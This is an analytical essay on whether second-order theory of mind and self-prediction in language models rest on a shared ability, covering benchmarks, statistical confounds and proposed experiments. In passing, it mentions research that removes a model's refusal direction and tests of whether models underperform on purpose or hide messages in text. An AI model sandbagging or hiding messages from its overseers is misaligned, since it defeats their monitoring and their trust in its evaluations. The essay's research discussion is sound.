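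*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) came closer to comparing self-prediction with prediction of others. In the board game Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives one hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, then try to guess the code. Eve does not know the keywords, but she can see the hints and codes from earlier turns.

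The researchers used the game to recreate the experiment with the misleading sweet box. On every turn after the first, they gave the model playing Eve three separate prompts. In the first, they asked it to guess the keywords. In the other two, they revealed the keywords, then asked what Eve had thought they were in one prompt and what a second eavesdropper would have thought in the other. They kept only the turns on which Eve had guessed wrong.

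They scored the answers in two ways. A model passed the weak version if its answer differed from the real keywords, which shows only that it did not assume Eve or the second eavesdropper knew them. It passed the strong version if its answer matched its original guess. Most models did well on both weak versions, but every model scored 10 per cent or less on both strong ones.

The question about Eve's earlier belief resembles a memory test, but the model could not see its original guess. It had to work out what it would have guessed from the old hints while ignoring the keywords it now knew. This is close to self-prediction, except that the researchers did not ask another model to predict the same guess.

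The strong tests are also very demanding, because all four words of each guess must match. If a model had a 56 per cent chance of reproducing each word, independently of the others, it would reproduce all four only about 10 per cent of the time. A score that allowed partial matches might reveal more self-knowledge.

The strong test about the second eavesdropper has a different problem because it compares the model's answer with the model's own original guess. Another player could reasonably make a different guess from the same hints, so the test rewards a model for assuming that the other player will guess exactly as it did. Both strong scores are near zero and both weak scores are mostly high, so the benchmark also leaves little room to detect a correlation.

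Another test asked the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52 per cent of the time, but every model except Llama predicted on almost every turn that she would succeed. They did so even on the first turn, when she had no earlier hints and could only guess at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords did not solve the problem. The models seem to have treated Eve as if she could use information that only Alice and Bob had. In the container game, models instead overestimated what their own player knew.

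Decrypto also has a place for second-order belief. Alice wants hints that Bob will understand and Eve will not, so Bob can do better by considering what Alice thinks Eve will guess. Lupu and colleagues derive a rule for this. In its simplest form, Bob gives each possible code the weight

*F* × (1 − *E*)

where *F* is how well the hints fit the code and *E* is the probability that Eve would guess it. Suppose two codes fit equally well, but Eve has a 60 per cent chance of guessing one and a 10 per cent chance of guessing the other. Their weights are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.9, so Bob should think the code that Eve is less likely to guess has about a 69 per cent chance of being right.

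Good results in the game do not show that a model reasons this way. Simple programs that matched words by how similarly people use them, without modelling Eve's beliefs, outperformed all the language-model teams Lupu and colleagues tested. The benchmark therefore gives a kind of self-prediction score, but no separate second-order score to compare it with.

### The comparison nobody has made

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the same models' results on a second-order belief test and a self-prediction test. The closest alternative pairs second-order belief with models' claims about their own minds.

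Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied three small open models trained to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers removed the direction in the models' activations that triggers refusal. This raised the models' ratings of their own consciousness by an average of 2.1 points, and their ratings of chatbots' minds by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

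Their theory-of-mind scores changed much less. Accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points on Street and colleagues' true-or-false stories and 0.8 on SimpleToM, and fell by 4.2 on Hi-ToM. None of these changes was statistically significant, nor was the change on the second-order statements in the true-or-false stories. The drop on Hi-ToM came close to significance, so removing the direction may have slightly reduced performance.

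Kim and colleagues changed the models directly, so they did not have to compare different models, which may differ in many ways at once. Their experiment is good evidence that developers can change what a model claims about its own mind without greatly affecting how well it reads others. But a claim to be conscious is self-knowledge only if it is accurate, which the researchers could not check. The models also answered questions about their own consciousness much as they answered questions about chatbots in general, so they may have been repeating a general view of AI systems.

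Researchers who make the missing comparison will have to choose which kind of self-prediction to measure. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well models know what they would do, and reports that frontier models have privileged access. But it also finds that success does not easily carry over from one task or model to another, so a single self-prediction score could be misleading.

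The design of *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) could be adapted to this question. The paper tests whether models that score higher on theory of mind also score higher on pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. It also tests whether a model's theory-of-mind score predicts its pragmatic reasoning better than its general language ability does.

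## Would a correlation show a shared ability?

If models that do well on a second-order belief test also do well on a self-prediction test, both tests might draw on a common ability. But the scores could also be correlated because some models are better at almost everything, or because of how researchers chose and ran the tests.

### How unrelated abilities can produce matching scores

General capability is the most obvious alternative explanation for a correlation. A stronger model follows instructions better, loses track of long texts less often and makes fewer careless mistakes, which helps on any test.

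Written reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose half of the models are allowed to write out their reasoning, which adds 20 points to each of their scores, and the two scores otherwise vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation across all the models would be 0.50, although it would be zero within each half. These numbers are invented, but the gain is realistic, since written reasoning raised the average second-order score on HOPTOM by about 17 points.

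Any other difference between models that helps on both tests can also produce a correlation. A sample that mixes base models with instruction-tuned ones could show one just because tuning makes models better at answering questions. The tests may also share a shortcut. If one uses stories about people leaving rooms and the other resembles the container game, a model could score points on both by assuming that anyone outside the room doesn't know what happened inside.

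### Removing general capability

Researchers can estimate what remains of a correlation after accounting for general capability. Let *r* be the correlation between the second-order and self-prediction scores, *a* the correlation between the second-order score and a measure of general capability, and *b* the correlation between the self-prediction score and that same measure. The partial correlation is

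(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The product *ab* is the correlation that the two scores would have if capability were their only connection. With the invented values *r* = 0.60, *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.70, *ab* is 0.56, and the partial correlation is

(0.60 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.09

General capability would therefore account for nearly all of a correlation that looks substantial.

This adjustment is only as good as the measure of capability. If a fifth of the variation in that measure were random error, *a* would fall to about 0.72 and *b* to 0.63, and the partial correlation would rise to 0.28 without any change in the models. A measure that itself depends on theory of mind would cause the opposite error, because adjusting for it would remove some of the shared ability the researchers are looking for.

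*On Emergent Social World Models* applies a similar adjustment to real data. Across 48 open models from seven families, average scores on theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning correlated at 0.68. Larger models and fine-tuned models did better overall, which would produce some correlation by itself. The researchers therefore took size and fine-tuning into account when predicting a model's pragmatic score. Adding the model's theory-of-mind score gave better predictions than adding its score on two general language tests.

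This is some evidence of a specific link, but language tests control for only a narrow range of skills. The ability to follow a story or reason through a problem could still explain the result. The comparison also leaves out model family, because the calculation did not reach a stable answer when it was included.

### How much one general factor explains

Factor analysis identifies a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations among many tests. Recent analyses of AI benchmarks have found one dominant variable, or general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used factor analysis, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a closely related method. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Zhu and Krakauer also recalculated the general factor's share of the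 variance after removing the trend with release date.

| Analysis | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Share explained by the general factor | Share after removing the release-date trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | not reported |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |

Zhu's percentages can't be compared directly with the others because they are shares of only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, not of all the variation. The fall in Zhu's figure is also uncertain, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

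In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a stand-in for model size. Removing the trend with size from one public leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary. Much of the correlation remained, so size explained only part of it.

In the analysis of 156 models, every benchmark correlated with the general factor at more than 0.76. Two tests that each correlated with it at 0.76 would correlate with each other at 0.58 through that factor alone. So if second-order belief and self-prediction both correlated this strongly with the general factor, a correlation of 0.60 between them would be unsurprising.

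Analyses of models' overall ability mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and practical work, so their findings may not extend to theory of mind or self-knowledge. In Ackerman's container game, when models answered without thinking first, their scores on the self task did not rise with their overall ability.

A dominant factor also leaves room for narrower abilities. Zhu used models' average scores on other benchmarks to predict their scores on four benchmarks of work tasks. With simple linear methods, the average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. But the three factors predicted less well than the average when the methods were based on decision trees.

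Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by removing the general factor from five benchmarks and correlating what remained of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but the method itself would produce almost the same average. All five benchmarks contributed about equally to the general factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. When five quantities always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, their correlations average about −0.25. Some individual correlations, such as the 0.59 between advanced mathematics and science, may still reflect real specialisation.

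A study of second-order belief and self-prediction could have the same problem. If its measure of general capability included both tests, controlling for that measure would artificially lower the correlation between them.

### How many models are enough?

With 28 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.74. The partial correlation of 0.09 in the invented example would have an interval of about −0.30 to 0.46, which is compatible with either no link or a moderate one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.30, researchers would need about 86 independent models.

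Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they are not independent. One developer's choices can affect several models and look like repeated evidence. Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers. In the extreme case where models from the same provider were interchangeable, the 28 would count as only seven observations, and the interval around a correlation of 0.50 would widen to between −0.41 and 0.91.

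*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) gives a small example of this dependence. The study ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model's responses. Only two models' rankings had a meaningful correlation (0.44), and both models were from OpenAI.

Researchers can allow for such similarities in their analysis. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, uses a regression that gives each model family its own baseline and lets the effect of model size differ between families. Without these terms, the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

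Counting one model several times causes a similar problem. Zhu's main analysis treated different reasoning settings of the same model as separate entries. With one entry per model, the general factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent, and adjusting for release date lowered that share by 24.1 points instead of 14.9.

### Leaked items and mixed measures

A large sample and a good measure of capability cannot make up for faulty scores. Random error tends to hide a correlation, as the lack of variation on the container game's self task illustrated, but contamination can hide or create one.

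Suppose half of the models had seen both tests in training and gained 20 points on each. The arithmetic from the written reasoning example would then give a correlation of 0.50 between the two scores, even if the abilities were unrelated. If a random half had instead seen only the second-order test and gained 20 points on it, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.35.

The second case is the greater danger here. A second-order test has the same answers for every model, so a model can memorise them. But the right answer to a self-prediction question depends on what the particular model does, so seeing the question in training would not normally reveal it.

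Averaging different measures of self-knowledge can also mislead. Besides the kinds described earlier, researchers have studied whether models can identify habits they have learned and recognise their own outputs (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). An average would represent a single ability only if the measures tended to rise and fall together. The poor transfer between tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* makes that doubtful.

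Averaging unrelated measures of self-knowledge could hide a real link between one of them and second-order theory of mind. Suppose three measures were unrelated to one another, and second-order scores correlated at 0.60 with one of them, the ability to predict short responses, but not at all with the other two. Second-order scores would then correlate at only 0.35 with the average of the three.

### Training one ability and testing the other

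Researchers could avoid many of these problems by changing one ability and measuring the other in the same model. They might train a model on second-order questions, then check whether it had become better at predicting its own behavior. Comparing it with a copy given the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, would show how much of the improvement came from training in general.

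Nobody appears to have done this with second-order belief and self-prediction. The closest evidence comes from Binder and colleagues, who found that self-prediction training did not consistently improve broader self-knowledge. They measured this with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The trained models also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves, at deliberately underperforming on tests, or at hiding messages in text.

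If self-prediction training does not carry over even to related tasks, it seems unlikely to help with a story about John and Mary. But a lack of transfer does not prove that two abilities are separate, because the training may have taught the models only to report a property of a short answer and left any broader ability unchanged.

A higher score after training may also not reflect a better grasp of nested beliefs. After Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM, it scored over 95 per cent on third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5 per cent on the easier first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. It had probably learned a shortcut, so any change in its self-prediction would not have been evidence about nested beliefs. Before testing for an effect on self-prediction, researchers should therefore confirm that training improves performance on a different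 second-order test. This is realistic, because Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement training with written reasoning, on data without known shortcuts, also improved scores on other theory-of-mind datasets.

Training on second-order questions may change how the model behaves, so researchers would have to score its predictions against its behaviour after the training. They would also need to give an outsider the same training and have it predict the model's behaviour. The table shows how they might interpret the results.

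| Result after second-order training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model and the outsider both predict the model better | A general skill at modelling agents, which the model also applies to itself |
| Only the model predicts itself better | Better use of information about itself |
| Neither predicts the model better | Separate abilities, or training that was too narrow |
| Arithmetic training improves self-prediction just as much | Better reasoning or instruction-following in general |

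The first result could also have arisen because training made the model's behaviour less varied and so easier for anyone to predict. Binder and colleagues faced the same problem, so they selected prompts on which behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, and their results held.

Reversing the experiment would show whether training on either ability improves the other. If models resembled the children whom Lecce and others studied, second-order training would improve self-prediction more than self-prediction training improved second-order scores.

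### Disabling a component and measuring both

Training can change many parts of a model at once, so disabling one component is a more direct test of whether two abilities depend on the same part.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) used this design on a network with a separate component for modelling itself. The researchers removed that component and repeated the experiment from 20 random starting points. Accuracy on the network's main task barely changed, falling from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. With the component, the network gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one about 92 per cent of the time, but this fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, when the component was removed.

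Without the component, the network gave every answer the same confidence, so the second result was inevitable. The experiment shows that one ability can survive the loss of another when the two rely on separate parts of a network, but a language model has no designated self-model component that researchers could remove to run the same test.

Researchers must first find the relevant parts of the model. *On Emergent Social World Models* did this for theory of mind by comparing activations on stories that require it with activations on closely matched stories that do not. One comparison used stories about false beliefs and another used economic games. The paper reports suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share mechanisms. The researchers also examined analogical reasoning and object tracking. This check was necessary because disabling something that every story task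 needs would harm both abilities without showing a specific link between them. The shared value slot described earlier would therefore be a poor target, since models use it for beliefs, facts and the contents of paintings.

The router for Anna's view of Ben's belief would be a better component to disable. If disabling it made a model worse at both second-order questions and self-prediction, but not at first-order stories or arithmetic, the two abilities would probably share a mechanism. If disabling it harmed only second-order answers, self-prediction would not depend on that router, though the two abilities might still share other parts.

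The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if disabling one component harmed second-order answers but not self-prediction, and disabling another did the opposite. With only one of these results, the unaffected ability might just be harder to disrupt. Kim and colleagues' experiment has this limitation, because they found a way to change models' claims about their own minds but no way to change only the models' theory of mind.

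Nobody has yet identified a component that a language model needs for self-prediction but not for other tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* links introspective reasoning to a process it calls "attention diffusion", and researchers may be able to start there. But a model that lost one component might use another to reach the same answer, so if removing a component had no effect, that would be weak evidence that it played no part.
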